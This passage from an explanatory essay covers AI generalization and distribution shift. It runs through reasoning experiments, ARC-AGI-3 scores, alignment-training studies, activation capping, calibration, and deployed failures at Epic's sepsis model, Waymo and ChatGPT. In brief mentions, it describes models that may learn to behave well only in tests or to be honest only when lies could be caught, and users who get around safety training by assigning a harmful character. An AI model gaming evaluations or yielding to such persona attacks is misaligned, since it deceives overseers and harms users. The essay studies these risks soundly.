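| RS | SR | 0% | 100% |
| SR | RS | 0% | 100% |

Given SS, a model took the first step correctly and then applied R instead of S, as in the familiar pair SR. A model trained only on RS did the steps of SR in the wrong order but still reached the right answer, because R and S give the same result in either order. Even the 0.01% seems to be coincidence, because R and S have the same effect on strings such as ANAN. There are 26 of these among the 456,976 four-letter strings, or about 0.006%.

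Models trained on four-letter strings also got no strings of three or five letters right, and tended to add or drop letters to make their answers four letters long. Inserting a meaningless symbol into a question lowered accuracy too. But a model quickly learned a new pair when only about 15 in 100,000 fine-tuning examples contained it. Zhao and colleagues concluded that this kind of reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

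They also prove that the average error on new cases is at most

training error + 2*B*Δ + a small sampling term,

where *B* is the largest possible error and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two distributions differ. If the test contains only cases that training never produced, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*, twice the largest error possible. The theorem therefore allows a model to be perfect on new cases, and the case for a mirage rests on the experiments.

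In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke disputes that case. He argues that applying a fixed list of operations is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and backing out of bad ones. He adds that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to be informative, and that people also reason badly outside their own fields. The objection about size is now much weaker, because the current version of the study found similar trends in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and in fine-tuned versions of two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

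The narrow training seems a more serious limitation. A model trained on only three pairs can get them all right by learning three fixed procedures, so the training doesn't require it to learn R and S as separate skills that it can recombine.

### Learning to combine skills

Models can learn to recombine skills if their training rewards it. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) made sure that a language model knew a set of string functions individually, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on combinations of them. The model learned to carry out combinations it had never practised, including longer ones, and it could also combine skills in a different task for which it had learned only the individual skills. Next-token training (learning to predict each successive piece of text) on the same data had none of these effects. *From Reasoning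 Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used 24 of the same functions and again found that adding reinforcement learning to supervised training substantially improved accuracy on combinations.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a model with 4 billion parameters to update lists, trees and other data structures. One version was trained on single insertions and deletions, and the other on whole sequences of them. Training on sequences improved performance on both single steps and sequences, while training on single steps gave little or no gain on sequences. The training problems had lengths from 5 to 10, and the gap persisted on test problems with lengths up to 30.

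Small errors explain part of this. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a chain of 20 steps only 36% of the time. Later steps may also start from situations missing from the single-step examples. On a task that splits into branches and then merges the results, the model trained on single steps did those almost perfectly but scored near zero on the whole task. He et al. also found that models given supervised training on worked solutions did well at familiar lengths but much worse on longer problems, where models trained with reinforcement learning held up better.

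How well models combine skills also depends on the subject. In *OMEGA* (2025), a model often scored above 69% on mathematical skills it had practised separately, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills together. Scores on problems that needed a new strategy mostly stayed near zero. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports better results for programs that simulate bouncing objects. Reinforcement learning raised a model's success rate from almost zero to 60–70% on problems that combined familiar features in new ways, such as a box that both rotates and moves. The paper's explanation is that a programmer can often merge two pieces of code, while a mathematical problem may need a step that neither skill contains. The model still failed on qualitatively new kinds of motion.

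### How far past the training range

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue measured how far reinforcement learning can extend a skill. They trained a small model from scratch on word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning at several levels of difficulty. For each test problem, they checked whether at least one of 128 attempts was correct.

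The model became more likely to solve problems of the original length on its first try, but it could not solve any that had been out of reach before. Training on slightly longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, enabled it to solve more problems, including some with 15 to 20 operations. The share it could solve rose by as much as 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were far too hard did not produce this gain.

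Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, a batch of 128 attempts will almost certainly include a correct one. If it succeeds one time in a million, only about one in 7,800 such batches will.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the story around the arithmetic, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill to a new setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the relevant training examples. At 1%, the skill transferred, even to the longest problems. The examples from the new setting were all very short, so the model needed only a little exposure to the setting to apply what it had learned about long problems elsewhere.

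Some of the solutions that emerge during reinforcement learning are practically absent from the original model. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a model on an invented grammar in which, for instance, *ae* can become *c* and *bc* can become *a*. They then set it problems too long to solve one rule at a time within the permitted answer length. With 1,024 attempts at each of 80 problems, the original model solved 17.5% of them and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve even the hardest kinds within 16 attempts.

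Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check each step. The model had learned to merge steps, such as turning *bae* directly into *a*. It also produced few invalid shortcuts, although the reward depended only on the format and the final symbol. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful answers worked less well because the model copied the invalid steps in those answers along with the useful ones.

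A model trained this way expands its training distribution beyond the original range. Each success becomes new training data, so problems that were at the edge of the distribution become familiar.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test whether the most capable models can handle something new, by putting them into small interactive games without telling them the rules or the goal. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

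| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | below 1% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September score under the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November scores under that setup in two posts, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6 Astra's notes described the games in a compact symbolic form, including what each control did.

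Working out rules during play is good evidence of learning in an unfamiliar situation. But the scores don't show how unfamiliar the games still were, because nobody outside the companies knows what the newer models were trained on. Practice on thousands of other small games would make a hidden game more familiar, much as training on billions of web images seems to have made overturned chairs more familiar. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the system impressive but added in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that nobody knew how robust its ability to build such models was.

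The score also depends on the software around the model. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the same version of Astra scored 62.7% with one setup and 99.9% with another. This 37-point gap makes it hard to say how well the model generalizes without specifying what it may store and use.

Some systems adapt to a problem while they work on it, which makes it less novel to them. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) credits this method and symbolic reasoning for progress in that year's ARC competitions. On the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the winning entry scored 91%, up from 24% a year before.

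### New theorems and a strict checker

In mathematics, researchers can be sure that some answers were not in the training data. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was unproved until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, and Claude outpaced him near the end. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

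This refutes any claim that language models can only repeat solutions they have seen. It is weaker evidence of how often they are right on unfamiliar problems, because a finished proof does not show how many attempts failed. Suppose each attempt at a theorem has a 0.1% chance of success. A system that makes 5,000 attempts, and uses a checker to reject the incorrect ones, has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one correct proof.

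The same search would be dangerous with a less reliable checker. A checker that accepted 1% of the wrong proofs would pass about 50 wrong proofs and about five correct ones. Reward models make errors far more often than that on the answers a search finds.

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes mathematics as exceptional because, when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, passing a sound checker is the goal itself. Searching for a high score therefore can't exploit a gap between the score and what people want. Safe driving and good advice have no comparable checker. A planner can thus go very far from its examples in mathematics without the risks it would run elsewhere.

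### Easy questions, asked more than once

The same models still make elementary mistakes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the researchers could measure whether a model was consistently right across variants and repeated tries.

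The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistency, the average fell to 85.8%, with scores between 80.5% and 92.4%. Given four tries, all five models could succeed on every group, so they had the necessary skills but did not answer reliably. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

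Repetition alone would produce much of the drop, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with random mistakes, gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. The scores also don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong.

Coffee mugs are familiar objects, so a system that became cautious only when its input looked unusual would probably answer the question about steam without added caution. An error rate of 3% hardly matters in a conversation, but it becomes a serious problem for an agent that takes hundreds of steps on its own.

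### Does good conduct carry over?

Developers also train models to behave well, but models need to do so in far more situations than developers can include in training. A model may behave well only in situations that resemble its training, and conduct is harder to test than skill because there is no proof checker for it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of alignment training on older Claude models. The test put a model into fictional dilemmas in which it could misbehave. Training on similar dilemmas improved the model's score on this test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's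 constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why.

A plausible explanation is that examples of good conduct fit many rules, including narrow ones such as "behave well in this sort of test", while advice and explanations give reasons that apply more widely. The results don't establish this, and a score near zero on one test leaves many situations untested.

Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct kind of training generalized poorly.

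Training can also change behavior unintentionally. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite a finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. To study such effects systematically, they trained four open models on values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time, and measured how much each model then followed 66 values when they conflicted with others.

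The effect of training is the change in a model's score divided by the largest change possible in that direction. If the score for honesty rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after training on some other value, the model has gained 0.2 of a possible 0.4, so the effect is 0.5. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.45, the model has lost 0.15 of a possible 0.6, so the effect is −0.25.

Similarity between the written descriptions of two values was almost uncorrelated with these effects (0.05). Similarity between a model's internal activations when it applied the two values correlated better (0.45), but still well below the maximum of 0.89 that any such measure could reach. People who choose training examples by what sounds related may therefore misjudge what a model will learn from them.

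### Broadening the training

If a system behaves unreliably outside its training distribution, one response is to widen that distribution until it covers the situations the system meets in deployment. Some alignment researchers propose generating many scenarios about the most important decisions, such as whether to evade human control, what to do with an opportunity to take power, and how to reason about one's own goals. They would also vary features that should not affect the decision, such as the setting, length and style of a request. The system could then remain useful in new situations, whereas a system with narrow concepts would have to avoid them.

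Training data can't cover every situation, because the number of possible situations grows too quickly with the number of features. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million combinations, and ten more multiply that by 1,024. A model doesn't need an example of every combination if it learns which features matter, but then its safety depends on how it generalizes. Researchers also have no agreed way to tell which features of a text matter to a model. For example, training a model for honesty might teach it to be honest in general, or only when somebody could find out that it had lied.

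Examples of rare, high-stakes decisions have to be invented. If a scenario is outlandish, a capable model may recognize it as a test and learn how to behave in tests. Training a model to say it has certain goals may also fail if the rest of its training rewards different ones, because a model that reasons well might notice the conflict.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer a way to measure part of the problem. Their framework replaces a single training objective with many requirements, each with its own situations and acceptable level of error. A driving system, for example, must imitate ordinary driving well enough and also avoid rare hazards, and doing better than necessary on ordinary roads can't make up for hitting a pedestrian. Developers leave some requirements out of training, then test whether the system meets those too.

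They prove how many new requirements such a test needs. To estimate, with probability at least 1 − δ, how much worse a system does on requirements in general than on those in training, to within ε on a scale from 0 to 1, it is enough to draw

*N* = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε²

new requirements and check 1/ε examples of each. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 3,506 requirements with ten examples each, plus as many checks on the training requirements.

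The estimate is an average, so completely violating one requirement in a thousand would change the score by at most 0.001. The new requirements must also be drawn at random from all the requirements people care about, but a requirement that nobody thought of cannot appear in the test. The authors acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture people's intentions is still an open problem.

### Limits on a model's internal activity

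Developers can try to hold a model to its familiar behaviour instead of widening its training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this inside the network. They recorded language models' activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, while the models played many different characters. The recordings differed most along a direction that ran from the models' usual helpful assistant to characters very unlike it.

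A model's position along this axis could drift during a conversation, especially when a user was emotionally vulnerable or asked the model to reflect on its own nature. The model was more likely to behave in harmful or bizarre ways when it was far from its usual position, so the researchers limited how far it could move. For example, if the usual readings lie above 3 and a conversation pushes the reading to 1, the method adds just enough activity along the axis to bring it back to 3. It changes nothing when the reading is in the usual range. This made the models' behaviour more stable in such conversations and when users tried to get around safety training by assigning the model a harmful character.

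The method resembles a conservative concept, with the range of normal activity serving as the approved examples. It avoids some of the trouble with measuring distances between texts, because two requests in very different words can shift the model's activity in the same direction. But it monitors only one direction among thousands, so, like the typicality test, it can miss anything that looks normal on its one measure. For example, a model's activity might stay within the permitted range while it gives dangerous advice in its ordinary, helpful manner.

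### Permission to quit

A simpler method is to explicitly tell an agent to quit when a situation seems too risky or uncertain. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12 language models on tasks with simulated tools, where a careless action could do harm. On scales from 0 to 3, the instruction raised the average safety score by about 0.4 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

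That is a good trade-off for a change that requires no retraining. But the agent still has to notice the risk. In CoinRun, the agent ran confidently past the coin, and an agent that is equally confident about a harmful action has no reason to quit. A simulation may also leave out some of the harm of stopping halfway through a task.

### What a model's probabilities reveal

A system could also decide when to stop based on the probabilities that a language model gives its possible answers. A model is calibrated if, for example, answers it gives 80% probability are right 80% of the time. OpenAI (2023) reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before the training that turned it into an assistant, and much less so afterwards.

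*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) examined how 15 models trained for chat answered multiple-choice questions. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers were consistently miscalibrated, but among models that did well on the questions, wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than right ones.

| Probability the model gives its answer | Share of answers that are right |
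|---|---|
| 99% | 85% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 70% | 40% |

Every probability in the table is too high, so a user who took them literally would trust the model too much. But a system that answered only when its probability was 99% would be right more often than one that always answered. More accurate models were also better at separating right answers from wrong ones by probability, but they were no better calibrated.

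Plaut and colleagues showed that if wrong answers carry a penalty, a model can improve its score by abstaining when its confidence is below a threshold. They chose the threshold using only a small number of questions with known answers. Those questions have to resemble the ones the model will be asked in use, because answers above the same threshold may be right much less often after a distribution shift.

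## Deployed systems in conditions they were not built for

Researchers who run a test know what they changed between training and use. When a deployed system fails, someone has to notice the failure and then work out whether unfamiliar conditions or something else caused it. Investigators have published enough detail to do this for a hospital alarm, a fleet of driverless taxis and a chat assistant. In all three cases, distribution shift explains at most part of the failure.

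### A sepsis alarm at new hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save a patient's life. In 2018, the hospital software company Epic Systems released a model that updates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

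*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of only 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was correct. Alerts could have helped most with patients who had not received antibiotics in good time, but the model caught only 183 of them.

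In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the tool's lower accuracy to how Epic had defined sepsis in training, rather than to the new hospital. Epic had identified its training cases from billing records and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned something closer to "sepsis that a clinician has already noticed", and it used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

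This resembles the tank photographs more than a distribution shift. The model learned a concept that fitted the training records but was not the one doctors wanted, and it would probably have disappointed them at the original hospitals too. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong by its own definition. The Michigan team changed the hospital and the definition at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from each.

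Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients triggering a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before a hospital system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer patients and those patients were sicker. The loss of patients without alerts would alone have raised the share to about 14%, but the number of alerts also rose, from 953 a day to 1,363. Michigan's nurses complained, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. The study did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been right.

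The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems that had made this adjustment, while the first version ran silently. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it without local adjustment at three hospitals around Boston.

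| Version and setting | AUC |
|---|---|
| First version, Epic's own figures | 0.76–0.83 |
| First version, Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 |
| First version, four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second version, same four systems, adjusted locally | 0.82–0.92 |
| Second version, Boston area, not adjusted | 0.86 |

The second version did better than the first at all four health systems, but the same alarm threshold would catch a different share of sepsis cases at different sites. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have to set its alarm at a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory, in Atlanta, at 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss many more cases.

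Both versions performed worse on sicker patients. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse at hospitals with more patients who had cancer or several illnesses, perhaps because their other symptoms look like sepsis. That would make the task itself harder, as dense wheat did in the photographs from new regions.

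Epic also advises hospitals to ignore the second version's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. This is a sensible kind of abstention, but in Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis already met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count, so the model could not provide a warning for them.

The AUC also depends on how it is calculated. Tuttle and colleagues got their 0.86 by using the highest score from each stay (or, for patients with sepsis, from the eight hours before sepsis began). When they judged the model's predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what clinicians see, the AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Both calculations used the same model and patients, yet the gap between the two AUCs is larger than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

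### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after learning of this from a media report. It describes the investigation in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

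Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company updated all 3,067 cars by 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

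The change was in the car's software, where one part began to send different predictions to another. This could be called a distribution shift for the part that received them. But stopped school buses are an ordinary sight on the road, so a detector that compared the camera's pictures with the training pictures would not have flagged anything unusual.

A different failure followed in Austin on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

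The car stopped and asked for help, as researchers who favour that approach would want. But their theorems compare the agent with its mentor, so they offer no protection when the mentor is wrong.

The records don't include a failure rate. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the 12 citations over 50 days are roughly one per 1.2 million miles. It would be more useful to know how many stopped school buses the cars met. Twelve citations would be a rate of 1.2% if they met 1,000 buses, but 0.012% if they met 100,000. Citations are also an incomplete count of incidents. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter from Austin that listed 19.

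It is hard to judge even whether the repair worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new review in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to the agency's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

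The filing shows that the problem continued after the update, but the update may still have reduced it, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before then. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten, most would have come after the update, but the monthly number would have fallen from ten to three.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

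On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025).

Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm before they cross (*Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025). During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights in one day. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and some cars held up traffic while they waited.

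Suppose the remote staff can answer 100 questions a minute and normally get 20. If an outage raises the number they get to 150, then after an hour 3,000 questions are waiting and a new one takes half an hour to reach the front. The proofs about asking for help show that a system will ask a limited number of questions, but they assume each answer comes at once. That assumption is least likely to hold in an emergency, because the same event makes conditions unfamiliar for every car. The event may also cut the connection between the cars and the staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that mobile networks failed too.

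Waymo had prepared for individual dark traffic lights, but they occurred more often than usual. The queue caused the problems, not any car's judgement about a junction. The cars also got in each other's way. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

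Waymo paused its service, instructed its cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights "more decisively". In effect, Waymo decided that its cars had been requesting human help too often. Human answers can be wrong, as in the Austin bus incident, but a car that requests less help relies more on its own assessment of the junction.

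### Writing down where a system may operate

Engineers' version of staying near the approved examples is the operational design domain, a written list of the conditions in which an automated system may operate, such as certain districts, road types, speeds, hours and weather. Waymo calls its cars Level 4. On the standard industry scale, this means that they need no human driver only within such limits, and that they must be able to stop safely by themselves if something goes wrong.

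Some limits are easy to monitor. A car can compare its position with a map, and the operator can check the forecast before sending the car out. Other limits can be monitored only if the car recognizes what is in front of it. When a car with a driver on board reaches a limit, it signals the driver to take over. A car without a driver has to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, which usually means pulling over or stopping.

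Vehicle regulations give these lists legal force. United Nations Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The system must detect when to hand back control and, if the driver doesn't respond, stop the car with its hazard lights on. California's 2018 rules for driverless cars require the manufacturer to declare the operational design domain and to certify that the car cannot drive itself outside it.

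US pilots have long had to keep to the limits in their aircraft's approved flight manual, which may, for instance, forbid flying into known icing. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the range of each of a component's inputs and how those inputs are distributed. The distribution matters as well as the range, as San Francisco's 7,000 dark traffic lights in one day show.

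An operational design domain sets a permitted range for each listed condition, much like the rectangle around good burrito recipes, and it has the same weakness. It can exclude a danger only if somebody listed a condition that separates the danger from ordinary driving. The Waymo car in Austin passed the bus in daylight and clear weather, on a dry road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour. Any plausible list for a city taxi would have allowed the trip. In its letter, Austin asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school, in effect proposing a new condition for the list.

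The car or its operator must also be able to detect a limit. In 2026, Waymo recalled cars because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. While working on a repair, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where and when the cars could operate, according to a recall letter from NHTSA. Another recall concerned cars that could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed. NHTSA says the temporary remedy was to restrict freeway driving, and the permanent one would be software that detects construction zones.

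In both cases the cars could not reliably recognize the danger, so Waymo kept them out of a broader set of conditions that it could recognize. This gives up many safe trips to avoid a few dangerous ones, a tradeoff that narrow concepts generally involve.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and that another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that Waymo issued two more recalls days later. One was for closed freeway lanes. The other was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic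 by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

Restricting a car to a mapped area doesn't keep it away from police officers and roadworks, which can appear on any street inside that area. If the car notices that something is wrong, it still needs somewhere safe to stop. San Francisco's stalled taxis had followed their cautious procedure, and they blocked streets while the city was trying to keep roads clear for emergency crews.

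### Safeguards in very long conversations

People can talk to a chat assistant about almost anything for as long as they like, so its developers cannot easily list the conditions it is built for. One such condition is the length of the conversation. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in common, short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

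OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time", in a statement published after cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. It gave no failure rates and did not explain the cause. Distribution shift is a natural guess, because a safeguard trained mostly on short exchanges may not carry over to conversations of several hundred messages.

But long conversations also give a model more chances to fail. If it mishandled one in a thousand risky messages, no matter how long the conversation had lasted, a person who sent 500 such messages would have a 39% chance of getting at least one bad answer. Language models also tend to continue a pattern, as Mixtral did with its silences, so one slightly worse answer may lead to another. OpenAI's wording suggests that the risk per message rises, but we would need failure rates for similar messages early and late in a conversation to separate these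 explanations.

Such rates are hard to measure in ordinary use because the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 500 in a million. In a million messages, a detector that found 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 450 messages correctly and about 10,000 by mistake. In roughly a quarter of cases, expert clinicians also disagreed about whether a response was acceptable.

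OpenAI therefore also tests its models on difficult conversations. In October 2025, it reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. This is encouraging, but the failure rate on this test, up to 5%, is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use, which could be much lower. The rate could also be higher for kinds of conversation that the test left out.

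*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) explains that a request can look harmless by itself but mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress. A filter that looked for unusual messages would miss such a request. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to connect the request with what came before, and a separate model now writes short notes about serious risks for ChatGPT to use in later conversations.

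In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave 70% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe.
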